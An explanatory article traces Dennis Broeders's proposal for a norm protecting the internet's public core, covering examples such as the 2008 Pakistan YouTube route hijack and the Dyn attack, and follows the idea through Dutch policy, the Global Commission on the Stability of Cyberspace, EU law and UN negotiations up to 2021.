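# Dennis Broeders and the norm to protect the public core of the internet

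## What is the public core of the internet, and what did Broeders propose?

The public core of the internet is the set of main protocols and infrastructure on which the whole internet depends. It includes the rules computers use to find and reach one another, but not the content they exchange. In 2015 the Dutch researcher Dennis Broeders proposed that governments agree not to interfere with this core, through an international norm, which is a shared expectation about how states should behave. The norms that United Nations members have adopted for cyberspace are of this kind, voluntary and without legal force.

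Broeders wrote the proposal at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. He led a small project team there and held a chair at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The council presented the Dutch report to the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, on 31 March 2015. The WRR (2015) released an English summary, Broeders's policy brief *The public core of the internet* (2015), in April, on the eve of a global conference on cyberspace in The Hague. The full English version, Broeders's book *The public core of the Internet* (2015), came out later that year.

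He then moved to Leiden University to run a research programme on cyber norms, and became a full professor in January 2021, according to Leiden University's *Broeders wants to establish a centre of excellence for Emerging Technology* (2021). The Foreign Ministry, which had received the report, later funded his work with a grant of 2 million euros for the successor programme, according to Leiden University's *The Hague Program on International Cyber Security* (2022). He is therefore not wholly an outsider to Dutch cyber diplomacy.

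The brief often uses "backbone" where the book uses "core", and the book often uses "standard" for "norm". Both call for an agenda that "departs from the notion of a global public good", meaning that it starts from that notion rather than rejects it. Elsewhere in the brief, the agenda "begins with" the same notion.

### Names, routes and a mistake in Pakistan

The Domain Name System (DNS), one of two parts of the core that come up repeatedly in this debate, translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 2015, for example, a lookup of the WRR's web address returned 80.95.169.156. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, manages the root at the top of the DNS hierarchy. Below it, separate registries keep the lists of names ending in .com, .nl and so on, and registrars sell individual names to customers. If lookups stop being consistent and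 accurate, users can no longer count on reaching the site they asked for.

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) handles the next step, getting data to the right address. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and none has a map of the whole. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The basic protocol does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

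Broeders's best-known example of what can go wrong dates from 24 February 2008. The Pakistani government had ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube, which it accused of carrying blasphemous material. At the time YouTube announced its addresses to the world as the block 208.65.152.0/22. The figure after the slash is the number of leading binary digits, out of 32, that all addresses in the block share, so a higher figure means a smaller block: a /22 holds 1,024 addresses, a /24 holds 256 and a /25 holds 128. The three addresses of YouTube's website all lay inside one smaller block, 208.65.153.0/24, as RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* sets out. (RIPE NCC is the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and some neighbouring regions.)

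Pakistan Telecom, the national carrier, diverted traffic for that /24 inside its own network. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *The Day the YouTube Died*, think it discarded the traffic, while the blog post *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) describes substitute machines at YouTube's addresses. Either method would have affected only Pakistan. But at 18:47 UTC the company also announced the /24 to PCCW Global, which connected it to the rest of the internet, and PCCW passed the announcement on. Within three minutes, 97 networks carried the false route.

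They accepted it for two reasons. First, CircleID explains that BGP relies on trust passed from neighbour to neighbour, and that PCCW had not checked its customer's claim. Second, when two announced blocks both contain a destination, routers choose the smaller one. YouTube's correct /22 stayed in place throughout, but routers chose Pakistan's /24 because it was smaller.

YouTube used the same rule to recover. At 20:07 it announced the identical /24. Routers then chose between the two equally specific routes on other grounds, such as the shorter path, so some traffic still went to Pakistan. At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the block, 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25, which took precedence over the false route on every router that received them. Many routers never received them, because such small blocks spread poorly. The episode ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the Pakistani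 routes.

In the book, Broeders writes that YouTube became inaccessible across the entire internet. RIPE NCC reports more cautiously that the route spread around the world, but that its data cannot show how many sites lost access. The case still shows that a domestic order, clumsily carried out, can disrupt a service for users in other countries. PCCW, a private company, also failed to filter its customer's announcements, as Brown and colleagues recommend. They list larger incidents going back to 1997, including one at the American utility Con Edison. A norm addressed to governments would remove only one cause of such breakdowns.

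### From shared dependence to a neutral zone

Broeders begins his argument for the norm by claiming that the core is a global public good, meaning that its benefits reach practically everyone and that maintaining it takes cooperation. Economists use a stricter definition, under which nobody can be shut out of a pure public good and one person's use leaves no less for others. Broeders concedes that the internet doesn't meet this definition, since access costs money and governments can cut it off, as Egypt's did in 2011. An economist would call it a club good, whose benefits go only to members. Broeders settles on "impure" global public good, because the engineers designed the protocols to include everyone and kept adding capacity as users arrived. This is a claim about design and purpose more than about economics. The rest of the argument depends only on the weaker claim that everyone relies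 on the same protocols.

Broeders then draws on Laura DeNardis, an American scholar of internet governance, who distinguishes governance *of* the internet's infrastructure from governance *using* it. The first means keeping the system running, which engineers and private organisations did for decades while most governments paid little attention. In the second, a government uses the infrastructure to control what people do online. Most such control leaves the core unharmed, but Broeders is concerned with the cases that harm it, which he believed were becoming more common.

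Censorship through DNS or routing, as in Pakistan, is one example, and copyright enforcement nearly became another. Two American bills, SOPA and PIPA, would have let the US government make infringing sites unreachable by interfering with DNS. Engineers objected that users could no longer trust DNS lookups, that a single block could take down thousands of unrelated sites, and that determined users could get around a block by typing the site's numerical address. The bills failed after mass protests in January 2012.

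His most serious examples involved security agencies. Edward Snowden's disclosures, which began in 2013, showed that the US National Security Agency had tried to weaken official encryption standards so that it could read protected traffic. Anyone who finds a weakness in a public standard can exploit it. Agencies also buy and hoard "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, used four. As long as an agency keeps a flaw secret, every other user of the software stays exposed, including those in the agency's own country.

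The disclosures also prompted plans in Germany, Brazil and elsewhere to keep data on national or regional routes. Broeders is less critical of these plans than many others are. He argues that local routing is harmless in itself but becomes a problem when a government blocks the routes to services elsewhere.

These examples go beyond the definition. Secret flaws in ordinary commercial software make the internet less safe, but such software is not one of the main protocols, so a norm that covers only the core would not obviously forbid hoarding those flaws.

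In each of these cases, the state that intervenes benefits, but the damage affects all users and eventually that state too, since its own economy runs on the same protocols. Broeders compares this to the security dilemma in international relations, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less safe, until all are worse off. He grants that the damage so far had been mostly incidental, but he worried that it would accumulate. He considered his proposal urgent because he expected that within about five years many more states would have the technical means that only a few powers had in 2015, and that they might come to regard interference as normal.

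He therefore proposed a norm of restraint, under which states should treat the core as a neutral zone and not interfere in it for the sake of their national interests.

### The three-part agenda

Broeders wanted governments to draft a norm first and spread it through UN bodies and regional organisations such as the Council of Europe, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union. He advised against starting with a treaty, because negotiations among many states tend to end at the lowest common denominator. He thought small countries could lead, and cited Ireland, which had no nuclear capacity when it made the proposal that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

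The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was a small group that discussed state conduct in cyberspace behind closed doors. The UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which took up the subject in 2019, admitted every member state. In 2015 Broeders wanted the norm to be pursued alongside the GGE's work, which focused on national security and on keeping cyber conflicts from escalating. A year later, in an essay for ORF, an Indian think tank, he named the GGE as the "first port of call".

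The second item is to separate internet security from national security. Internet security means that the network works and is safe for all its users. In national security, a state puts its own interests first and treats the internet as both a source of threats and an instrument. The two lead to different responses to the same incident. If a flood of junk traffic knocks out a website, a police officer looks for a culprit to arrest, while a technician from a computer emergency response team (CERT) tries to get the site back up. CERTs in different countries share information largely because their staff trust one another. At a 2013 meeting, Yurie Ito of Japan's CERT warned that this trust could break down if others came to see the teams as instruments of state competition. Under the heading "Let CERTs be CERTs", Broeders called for a strict division between CERTs and the military and intelligence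 services, even where money and skilled staff are scarce.

The third item is wider coalitions. Broeders's main evidence was a December 2012 conference in Dubai, where members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met to revise a telecommunications treaty. He thought the new text would increase state influence over the internet. Eighty-nine states signed it, including China, Russia and many Arab states. The West and its friends were in the minority of 55 that did not, which included the United States and the members of the European Union.

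The brief calls this a vote, but the numbers are counts of signatures. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed* confirms the 89, out of 151 member states present. Khalil (2012) reported the chairman's remark that some of the 55 needed to consult at home first, so they were not a solid bloc of opponents. They also included non-Western countries such as India, Mongolia and Peru. This mix rather supports Broeders's view that diplomats would gain more from talking to the many governments with no fixed position, the "swing states", than from further agreement among allies. He drew on a list of thirty such states by the researchers Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus, which included Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

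He also wanted governments to deal with Google, Microsoft and other large companies through diplomacy, because these companies own and run much of what people use online. He pointed to the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights as a possible model for the companies' duties, and suggested a similar process to settle what companies and governments owe each other in protecting the core.

### A deliberately narrow norm

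Broeders appealed to governments' self-interest to persuade them to restrain themselves. He used a WRR term, "extended national interest", for an area where a country's own interests coincide with a global public good. The Netherlands hosts one of the world's largest internet exchanges, and estimates he cites put the internet's share of the Dutch economy between 4 and 5.3 per cent. Other digitised countries depend on the core in a similar way. But this dependence does not guarantee restraint, because, as he observes, one part of a government may work to keep the internet reliable while another part makes it less so.

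He kept the concept narrow because states have legitimate interests online, and the norm had to leave room for them. The book discusses free speech and mass surveillance only where policy interferes with the internet's underlying workings, and the essay for ORF limits the public good to a subset of protocols and infrastructure. He expected direct international regulation of intelligence agencies to fail because of state sovereignty. A rule protecting the core could constrain the agencies indirectly, with national parliaments and courts checking compliance, and others could use it to judge even states that had never accepted it.

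Broeders left the size of the core uncertain. It clearly includes the Internet Protocol and excludes the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent, but he admits that the boundary is hard to draw in the layer of standards and organisations between the cables and the content. The wording of the prohibition also varied. The 2015 brief rules out "intervention by governments" in one place but only "unwarranted intervention" in another, and by 2016 he was referring to action that "damages the public core". The first wording forbids even harmless intervention, the second requires someone to judge what is warranted, and the third requires proof of harm.

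## How did the idea become Dutch policy and an international commission's norm?

The Dutch cabinet took nearly fourteen months to answer Broeders's report. On 19 May 2016 the foreign minister, Koenders, sent parliament a joint reply to the WRR and to the Advisory Council on International Affairs. The council had compared the internet to the open sea and wanted the state to do little beyond upholding the law and civil liberties there. In *Kabinetsreactie op AIV advies*, Koenders (2016) accepted that the core has features of an international public good that transcends the interests of individual states and companies. He also conceded that a state can act lawfully and still damage the core in ways that hurt other states. He wrote that activities that may affect the core call for restraint because so much depends on the digital domain.

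The cabinet also narrowed the core. Broeders had included infrastructure as well as protocols, and had left the outer boundary open. Koenders pointed out that neither the report nor any international agreement defined the core, and took the "core protocols" as his starting point. He named only TCP/IP, the two protocols that underlie all internet traffic. IP carries packets of data to the right address, and TCP checks that they arrive complete and in order.

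The cabinet turned down most of Broeders's second recommendation, to keep internet security apart from national security. Koenders replied that a single threat often involves several kinds of security, so complete separation would be difficult or undesirable. The Dutch intelligence services already shared what they learned about attacks with the National Cyber Security Centre, which houses the government's CERT. He thought companies and citizens gained from this. On the third recommendation, to win over the swing states, he said the government was already doing what the WRR advised.

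In June 2016 the Labour party and the liberal party D66 asked why the cabinet's definition of the public core left out DNS, routing and technical standards, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the lower house's record of the exchange. The cabinet answered in August that TCP/IP belonged to the core "in any case" and that it would consider DNS and routing in further study. D66 also wanted the cabinet to promise not to support any proposal to interfere with the technical working of the internet. The cabinet promised only restraint, a balance between freedom, security and economic interests, and a check against existing law.

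D66 had particular bills in mind. One would give the gambling regulator a power that D66 thought interfered with the internet's technical working. The cabinet denied that it did. Others would let Dutch services hack computers abroad without requesting legal assistance and intercept data in bulk. On these, the cabinet pointed to stronger oversight of the intelligence services, and added that international rules bind the Netherlands only once states have agreed on them and the Netherlands has accepted them. This was a sizeable reservation, because Broeders wanted the norm to influence conduct before any treaty existed.

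### Two ways to define the core

On 11 July 2016, between the questions and the answers, the foreign ministry held a workshop in The Hague to prepare its position for the 2016-2017 round of the GGE. Engineers and non-governmental organisations from several countries took part. They defined protection of the core as protecting the "general availability and integrity" of two basic functions of the global internet, forwarding and naming. Forwarding means passing packets from network to network towards their destination, and DNS handles naming.

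Broeders described this functional approach, and an alternative that lists components, in the Observer Research Foundation's *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (2017). The alternative is a layered definition with three parts:

- the logical infrastructure, such as TCP/IP, DNS and the routing protocols;
- the physical infrastructure, such as DNS servers and sea cables;
- the organisational infrastructure, such as CERTs and internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another.

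The layered definition settles the most important cases. Broeders wrote that even the narrowest version includes TCP/IP, DNS and routing, so the cabinet's working definition of 2016 fell short of his minimum. The layered definition leaves open where the list ends, since other protocols might qualify, and servers and cables lie on the territory of particular states. There was one precedent for protecting the organisations, a 2015 agreement in the GGE that states should not attack one another's CERTs or use their own to attack others.

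Under the functional definition, diplomats can agree on a norm without first agreeing on a full inventory. The definition would also still apply if the technology changed, since a new routing protocol would still forward traffic. But Broeders admits that somebody must eventually decide which components are vital to the two functions. The word "general" is also imprecise, because the workshop's formula gives no number of users or countries that must lose service before availability counts as damaged. CERTs fit the definition less well, since they neither forward traffic nor resolve names.

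Broeders thought that the public core did not need a precise definition yet. The GGE's 2015 report refers repeatedly to critical infrastructure without defining it, and states still found the term useful. The comparison is only partly convincing, because each state decides which of its own systems are critical, whereas the core is common to all. Two governments that draw the core's boundary differently therefore also disagree about what each may do to the other.

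### Restraint, with room for cyber operations

The Netherlands proposed a norm to the 2016-2017 GGE, but that round ended without a consensus report. Meanwhile, in February 2017, the Dutch cabinet published its first international cyber strategy, *Building Digital Bridges*, in which it recognised a need to "exercise restraint when engaging in activities that can affect that public core". It wanted the technical community to maintain the core as far as possible, with the state in a supporting role.

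This sentence covers any activity that could affect the core, but the duty it imposes is weak. Broeders had asked states to stay out of the core, whereas a government that exercises restraint may still intervene in it. Elsewhere in the strategy, the Dutch government insisted on keeping enough scope for "lawful, necessary and proportional cyber operations" and promised "extreme restraint" in using offensive capabilities. It did not explain which commitment would prevail if a lawful operation affected the core.

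Six years later the emphasis had changed. A government evaluation, IOB's *Verbeter de verbinding*, found that the Netherlands had a strong international profile in this field, but that its foreign ministry had a small team and limited knowledge of cybersecurity. It also recommended a new strategy, and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, sent one for 2023-2028 to parliament with the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2023). This strategy equates the core with the internet's "technical layer", according to Security Management's *Kabinet presenteert nieuwe internationale cyberstrategie*, and the government pledged to protect it, partly to prevent fragmentation.

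Fragmentation means the break-up of the internet into networks that no longer connect properly. *Development of internet standards is no longer a purely technical matter*, from the .nl registry SIDN, gives a fuller account. The government feared that Russia and China would move the management of the internet to the ITU, where states decide. It also saw European legislation as a pressure on multistakeholder governance, because EU internal-market laws often affect DNS. So by 2023 Dutch concern about the core was largely about who runs it, whereas the 2017 strategy had focused on operations that might affect it.

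### The Global Commission and its norm

The 2017 strategy also contained a plan for a Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a forum outside the UN for discussing voluntary standards of conduct. The Dutch government launched it that month, and two think tanks, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the EastWest Institute, ran its secretariat. The commission's three chairs came from Estonia, the United States and India. The 26 other commissioners included experts from Russia and China and three Dutch members: Uri Rosenthal, a former foreign minister, Marietje Schaake, then a member of the European Parliament, and the internet engineer Olaf Kolkman. Broeders was not on the published list of commissioners, advisers and research chairs.

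The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace took up his idea at its first full meeting, in Tallinn in June 2017. As Broeders noted for the Observer Research Foundation, the commissioners put protection of the public core at the top of their research agenda. In New Delhi that November, they issued their first norm in the *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). Under the norm, neither governments nor anyone else should carry out or "knowingly allow" activity that "intentionally and substantially damages" the core's general availability or its integrity.

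Neither of the text's two footnotes credits Broeders or the WRR, but the norm clearly descends from their idea. The Dutch government had adopted the concept, proposed it to the GGE and then founded the commission, and the 2016 workshop had used the terms "general availability" and "integrity". The commissioners changed the workshop's "and" to "or", so the norm covers damage to either one.

The commissioners made further changes to Broeders's 2015 proposal. They extended the norm from governments to companies, criminals and anyone else, and the words "knowingly allow" give a government some responsibility for attacks that it tolerates from its own territory. They replaced his ban on unwarranted intervention, which concerns what a state does and whether it has a good reason, with a ban on damage, which concerns the result. They also added two thresholds of harm to a proposal that had none.

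The first is intention. In the commission's sentence, "intentionally" modifies "damages", so someone must have meant to do the damage, not just to change a route or install a device. The norm does not cover accidents or, on a strict reading, recklessness, where an agency knows of a risk to everyone else and goes ahead anyway.

The second threshold is scale. The Global Commission later explained that "general availability" requires a substantial impact on the general population. States that support the norm may therefore still carry out operations that are narrower in purpose and scope. An attack that disconnects one military headquarters would usually be allowed, even if it went through a router in the core.

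Espionage falls outside the norm for a different reason. The norm covers the availability of systems and the integrity of their data, but not the data's confidentiality. A spy who only copies traffic leaves the service running and the data unaltered. In the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Norms Through Singapore* (2018), the commissioners explained a separate norm, against tampering with products, and accepted the interception of a limited number of users' devices for military espionage or criminal investigation. They did not extend this to activity "within the basic infrastructure of the public core itself", which they thought could weaken trust in cyberspace. Even so, the wording of the public core norm does not forbid spying there.

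The 2017 text also opened with a reservation, "without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which left intact whatever international law already allowed or required. The commission dropped these words from the later version of the norm.

### A survey and a growing list

The commissioners next had to say what the core contains. A working group surveyed experts on communications infrastructure and cyber defence, who rated categories of infrastructure from zero ("unworthy of special protection") to ten ("essential to include in the protected class"). Every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01. On this basis the commissioners settled in 2018 on four elements, which they announced in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Global Commission Proposes Definition of the Public Core of the Internet*:

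- the routing and forwarding of packets;
- the systems that allocate and look up names and addresses;
- cryptographic tools that secure connections and prove identity, such as the certificates with which a browser checks that it has reached the genuine site;
- physical transmission media, such as cables.

The survey only weakly supports any particular boundary. The announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor the score of any single category. Even the lowest score was well above five, so the results gave little reason to leave anything out. One might expect experts who spend their careers on such systems to rate them highly. They also answered a question about what deserves protection, not about how much states would agree to leave alone.

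In the later version, the Global Commission added software and data centres to the list, and its examples under the older headings include password managers, mobile networks and broadcasting. It called the list non-exhaustive and expected that it might broaden further. Broeders, by contrast, had advised keeping the core close to the minimum that the internet needs to function, since each addition gives some government a reason to reject the norm. The length of the list matters less, though, when only intentional and substantial damage violates the norm.

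The Dutch government also widened its definition of the core, in a later letter to parliament, to cover infrastructure as well as the central protocols. It cited the cabinet response of 2016 for this definition, although Koenders had confined the core to protocols in that response. The government also told parliament that support for Dutch ideas was growing partly because they drew on the work of the Global Commission, which the Netherlands backed. By then the government and the commission were influencing each other, so the commission's agreement with the government is not independent confirmation of the Dutch view.

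### Three cases

The norm that grew from Broeders's proposal probably does not cover his leading example of the danger, Pakistan's disruption of YouTube in 2008. Routing is part of the core under every definition, and a false route that spreads around the world is a failure of integrity. But the Pakistani government meant to block one site at home, and the leak abroad was by all appearances a mistake, so the damage to the core was not intentional. Two hours without one website may also not count as substantial damage. PCCW passed the false route on without checking it, which is not the same as knowingly allowing the damage.

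The attack on Dyn comes closer. Dyn was an American company that answered DNS lookups for large websites. On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded its servers with traffic from the Mirai botnet, a collection of hijacked cameras, routers and other household devices. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other services became unreachable or unreliable for several hours, mainly in North America and Europe, although the sites themselves were working. DNS is part of the core, and millions of people noticed the outage, so the damage was arguably substantial.

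The commission's norm binds private individuals like the attackers, which Broeders's would not have done, but intention is again an obstacle. According to the US Justice Department, which announced one attacker's guilty plea in December 2020, the group had been trying to take Sony's PlayStation network offline. If that was their only aim, they did not intend general damage to DNS, though one could argue that anyone who floods a large DNS provider intends the obvious consequences. The commission's separate norm against commandeering the public's devices for botnets fits the case better, because it does not depend on what the attackers hoped to achieve.

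Suppose an intelligence agency secretly taps an undersea cable and copies everything that passes through. The cable belongs to the core under the commission's definition. But if the traffic keeps flowing unaltered, neither availability nor integrity suffers, so the tap does not violate the norm, however many people it exposes. If the agency accidentally breaks the cable while installing the equipment, the damage is unintended. The norm would clearly apply only if the agency cut the cable on purpose and the loss of capacity affected a large population. A single cut might not be enough where other cables can take over the traffic.

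### Adoption in Paris, Brussels and beyond

Others were using related language before the Global Commission met. In 2016 the Internet Society, which represents much of the technical community, wrote of "collective stewardship towards the public core of the Internet". The same year an earlier body with a similar name, the Global Commission on Internet Governance under Carl Bildt, urged UN members not to use cyber weapons against the internet's core infrastructure. In his brief for the Observer Research Foundation, Broeders lists both as signs that the idea was gaining ground. He claims only that the Bildt recommendation "resonates" with his own, and a body worried about cyber weapons could have reached it independently.

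The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace borrowed much more clearly from the Global Commission. President Emmanuel Macron of France launched this voluntary declaration, open to governments, companies and civil society groups, on 12 November 2018. One of its principles is to prevent activity that "intentionally and substantially" damages the public core, which is the Global Commission's wording. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China stayed out.

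The European Union put the concept into law, though in a different role. An EU law begins with recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own, followed by the operative articles. In the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a recital describes the public core of the open internet as "its main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good". Broeders summarised his own report in almost exactly these words, so here the borrowing from the WRR is hard to doubt, even without a citation. Schaake sat in both the European Parliament and the Global Commission and may have passed the wording on, but the match does not prove that she did.

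The Act's operative provision, in Article 5, is more modest. It gives ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the task of helping member states and EU institutions develop policies to sustain the general availability or integrity of the public core. Unlike Broeders's norm, it does not prohibit governments from doing anything.

The NIS2 directive of 2022 goes further, requiring in Article 7 that each member state's national cybersecurity strategy include a policy on sustaining the "general availability, integrity and confidentiality" of the public core, including undersea cables where relevant. The Global Commission had left out confidentiality, which is the property a cable tap violates. The duty is binding, but it only requires states to have a policy and does not ban them from tapping cables.

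Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 to finish. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the Cybersecurity Act and amendments to NIS2. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must adopt such proposals before they take effect.

In April 2022, the United States, the EU and several dozen other governments launched the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. Its signatories promise not to undermine the technical infrastructure essential to the internet's "general availability and integrity". The declaration has no legal force and does not use the term "public core". Its phrasing matches language that UN experts had agreed on the year before, so the UN text is a likelier immediate source than Broeders or the Global Commission. SIDN reports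 that the Dutch government, in its 2023-2028 strategy, saw the declaration as a possible common basis for working with emerging, non-Western countries.

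## Why did some states object, and what did the United Nations accept?

After 2015, Broeders defended the norm at conferences in many countries. He answered two of the main objections he heard there in his 2017 brief for the Observer Research Foundation. Some critics argued that the internet's cables and servers belong to the states where they are located. Others argued that a state that holds back while its rivals do not will only weaken itself. Both arguments were relevant to the UN negotiations that began in 2019.

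### Sovereignty and the Rhine

According to the sovereignty objection, the internet cannot be a global public good because every cable and server farm lies on or under some country's soil and is subject to that country's law. Broeders accepts the point about territory for much of the hardware but not for the protocols. The rules for naming and forwarding have no location, so it is hard to see how any one state could be sovereign over them.

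For the hardware, he argues that a state's authority over equipment on its territory does not include a right to harm everyone else with it. If the United States turned off all the DNS root servers on its territory, users around the world would suffer. He lists several rules that might restrain a state: ITU provisions against harmful interference with other countries' networks, the "no harm" principle in environmental law, and due diligence, a state's duty to stop others from using its territory to cause injury abroad. He uses the Rhine as a model. Each country has undisputed sovereignty over its own stretch of the river, but toxins dumped upstream flow into the next country. Switzerland, Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have therefore accepted a binding convention on the river, overseen by an international commission.

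The legal part of this reply is tentative, since Broeders writes only that such rules "might" apply and admits that the legal character of the harm is unclear. The Rhine comparison is also weaker than it seems. A handful of countries in one region negotiated a treaty about a river whose water they can test, while Broeders wanted nearly two hundred countries to accept a voluntary norm and had advised against starting with a treaty. His argument also rests on harm abroad, so it doesn't protect people from their own government. A government that cut off its own population, as Egypt's did in 2011, would owe other states nothing under it as long as their traffic kept flowing.

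### The cost of going first

Advanced cyber capabilities give a few states an advantage, and in 2017 no norm forbade them to attack the core or to attack others through it. The national security objection is that a state that gave up this option would lose out to rivals that refused the norm or accepted it and cheated.

Broeders replies with an argument he had already used in 2015, the security dilemma, in which states that arm to protect themselves can leave everyone less safe. He thinks the danger is especially great in cyberspace because intelligence operations are hard to tell apart from preparations for an attack, so a state may misread an intruder's intentions. A clear rule about the core would remove one source of such mistakes.

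This explains why states would be better off if all of them showed restraint, but not why any one government should go first, which was the objection. Broeders concedes that there are "no easy answers" and says that governments must weigh the risk of being cheated against the risk of escalation, but he does not show that escalation is the greater risk. In *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*, Broeders (2021) still wrote that the objection "cannot be fully discarded". Cheating would also be hard to prove. He notes in the same article that most diversions of internet traffic are unintentional, so a state caught diverting it could plausibly blame a badly configured router.

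The Global Commission's version forbids only intentional and substantial damage, so a state gives up less by following it but also gains less when its rivals accept it.

### A proposal attached to an older norm

The UN already had eleven voluntary norms, which the GGE had recommended in 2015. The General Assembly had called on all states, by consensus, to be guided by them. Two of these norms, known by their paragraph numbers as 13(f) and 13(g), deal with critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society. Under 13(f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Under 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure.

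After the 2016-2017 round of the GGE failed, the General Assembly approved two competing successors. The United States sponsored a new GGE with 25 experts, and Russia sponsored the OEWG. Marconi and Greco (2025) report in *Regulating Cyberspace* that Russia presented its group as a way to avoid "club agreements", while the United States and its partners feared that sovereignty would dominate the discussion.

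The OEWG published the papers that states submitted, and Broeders used them in his 2021 article to follow the negotiations draft by draft. The Dutch foreign ministry, which took part in the talks, funded this work. He warns that the papers may give a false picture of how much support a proposal had, because some states prefer to negotiate without putting anything in writing.

The Netherlands submitted the Global Commission's wording to both groups as guidance on applying 13(f), rather than as a new norm. This would also bring the core under 13(g). The tactic was sensible because several governments did not want to add to the 2015 list. But 13(f) covers only conduct that already violates international law, and each state decides which of its systems are critical. The Dutch were therefore fitting a shared resource into a category designed for national ones. Norm 13(g) also gives states a duty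 to protect critical infrastructure, whereas Broeders had asked them not to interfere with the core.

### How the name disappeared

Jürg Lauber, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the OEWG, published his first draft on 11 March 2020. Its paragraph on norms that states had proposed included protection of the "general availability or integrity of the public core" and a proposal to reaffirm that states hold "the primary responsibility" for a secure digital environment. The pandemic prevented a meeting, so Lauber asked for written comments. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021), 18 of the 49 comments from states referred to the public core directly or indirectly.

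*UN OEWG developments* (Hellerstein, 2020) passes on a note by ICANN staff that quotes comments from many states. Germany repeated the Dutch text and called protection of the core a useful addition to the existing norms on critical infrastructure. Broeders records that Brazil also supported including the core and wanted the same protection for the computer systems behind elections.

China asked the group to "avoid introducing concepts that have not gained global consensus yet", and gave the public core as its example. The only other reason it gave was limited time. Yet in the same comments China hoped to see its own proposals in the report, including one on cyber sovereignty, which had no more consensus than the public core did.

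Broeders quotes a British comment that expressed concern about the concept of a public core but fully supported protecting the internet's general availability. In its written response to the draft, the UK (2020) also wanted the group to focus on implementing the 2015 norms and considered internet governance outside the group's mandate. The United States warned that singling out particular kinds of infrastructure could give some issues precedence over others.

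States also disagreed over the word "supranational". At Singapore's suggestion, Lauber had written that supranational critical information infrastructure could be a special category that all states would share responsibility for protecting. Twelve civil society groups took this to include DNS and the rest of the public core. But the word suggests an authority above the state, and according to *Core concerns* (Broeders and Sukumar, 2024), the United States, Estonia, France and Japan rejected it. The United States could not tell whether delegates meant the same thing by "supranational", "trans-border" and "transnational". Estonia pointed out that most such infrastructure lies within national jurisdictions, and Japan worried that unclear concepts would lead governments to undervalue their national infrastructure.

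This was largely the sovereignty objection again, but here it came from the United States and its allies rather than from Russia or China. They were divided on the broader point. The EU, which includes Estonia and France, wrote that critical infrastructure was increasingly transnational, and Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands supported recognising this.

In the second draft, which the OEWG (2020) received in late May, Lauber kept the reference to the public core and changed "supranational" to "transborder" in the passage on norms. He dropped the term "public core" from the next version, the "zero draft" of early 2021. There he mentioned only the importance of ensuring "the general availability and integrity of the Internet", in a section for points that did not have full consensus.

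The Netherlands, the original sponsor, helped to find a replacement for the term "public core". In its statement on the zero draft, it told the group that it had contacted the countries with concerns and arrived at the wording "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the internet". In their *Joint CS feedback on first draft*, some civil society groups still wanted the report to mention "not interfering with the public core". Lauber moved his own, shorter phrase into the part of the text meant for consensus, and the OEWG adopted its final report on 12 March 2021.

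### From a prohibition to an endeavour

In that report, all UN members called malicious activity that affects the internet's general availability or integrity "a real and growing concern". In the section on norms, they agreed on the need to protect critical infrastructure, "along with endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". The GGE, which finished a few months later, used the Dutch replacement almost word for word as an example of critical infrastructure that "provides services across several States".

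| Text | What it covers | What it asks | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch proposal, 2020 | General availability or integrity of the public core | Do not conduct or knowingly allow activity that damages it intentionally and substantially | State and non-state actors |
| OEWG report, March 2021 | General availability and integrity of the internet | Endeavour to ensure it | States |
| GGE report, 2021 | Technical infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability or integrity | Treat it as an example of critical infrastructure, to which the 2015 norms apply | States |

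The main benefit of the substitute wording was that more states supported it. China had wanted to leave the concept out and the United Kingdom had disliked the name, but both accepted the new wording. The GGE's experts also acknowledged that some critical infrastructure serves many countries at once, which was much of what Singapore had wanted to establish with the term "supranational".

The main loss was the prohibition, which would have let an injured state point to a forbidden act and call it a violation. A commitment to endeavour requires only effort, so a government that diverts another country's traffic could still cite its cybersecurity programmes as proof that it is trying. The OEWG's sentence also leaves out companies, criminals and attacks that a government knowingly allows. It is wider than the Dutch proposal in that it covers the whole internet and sets no threshold of intention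 or scale, but this probably matters little when states have promised only to try.

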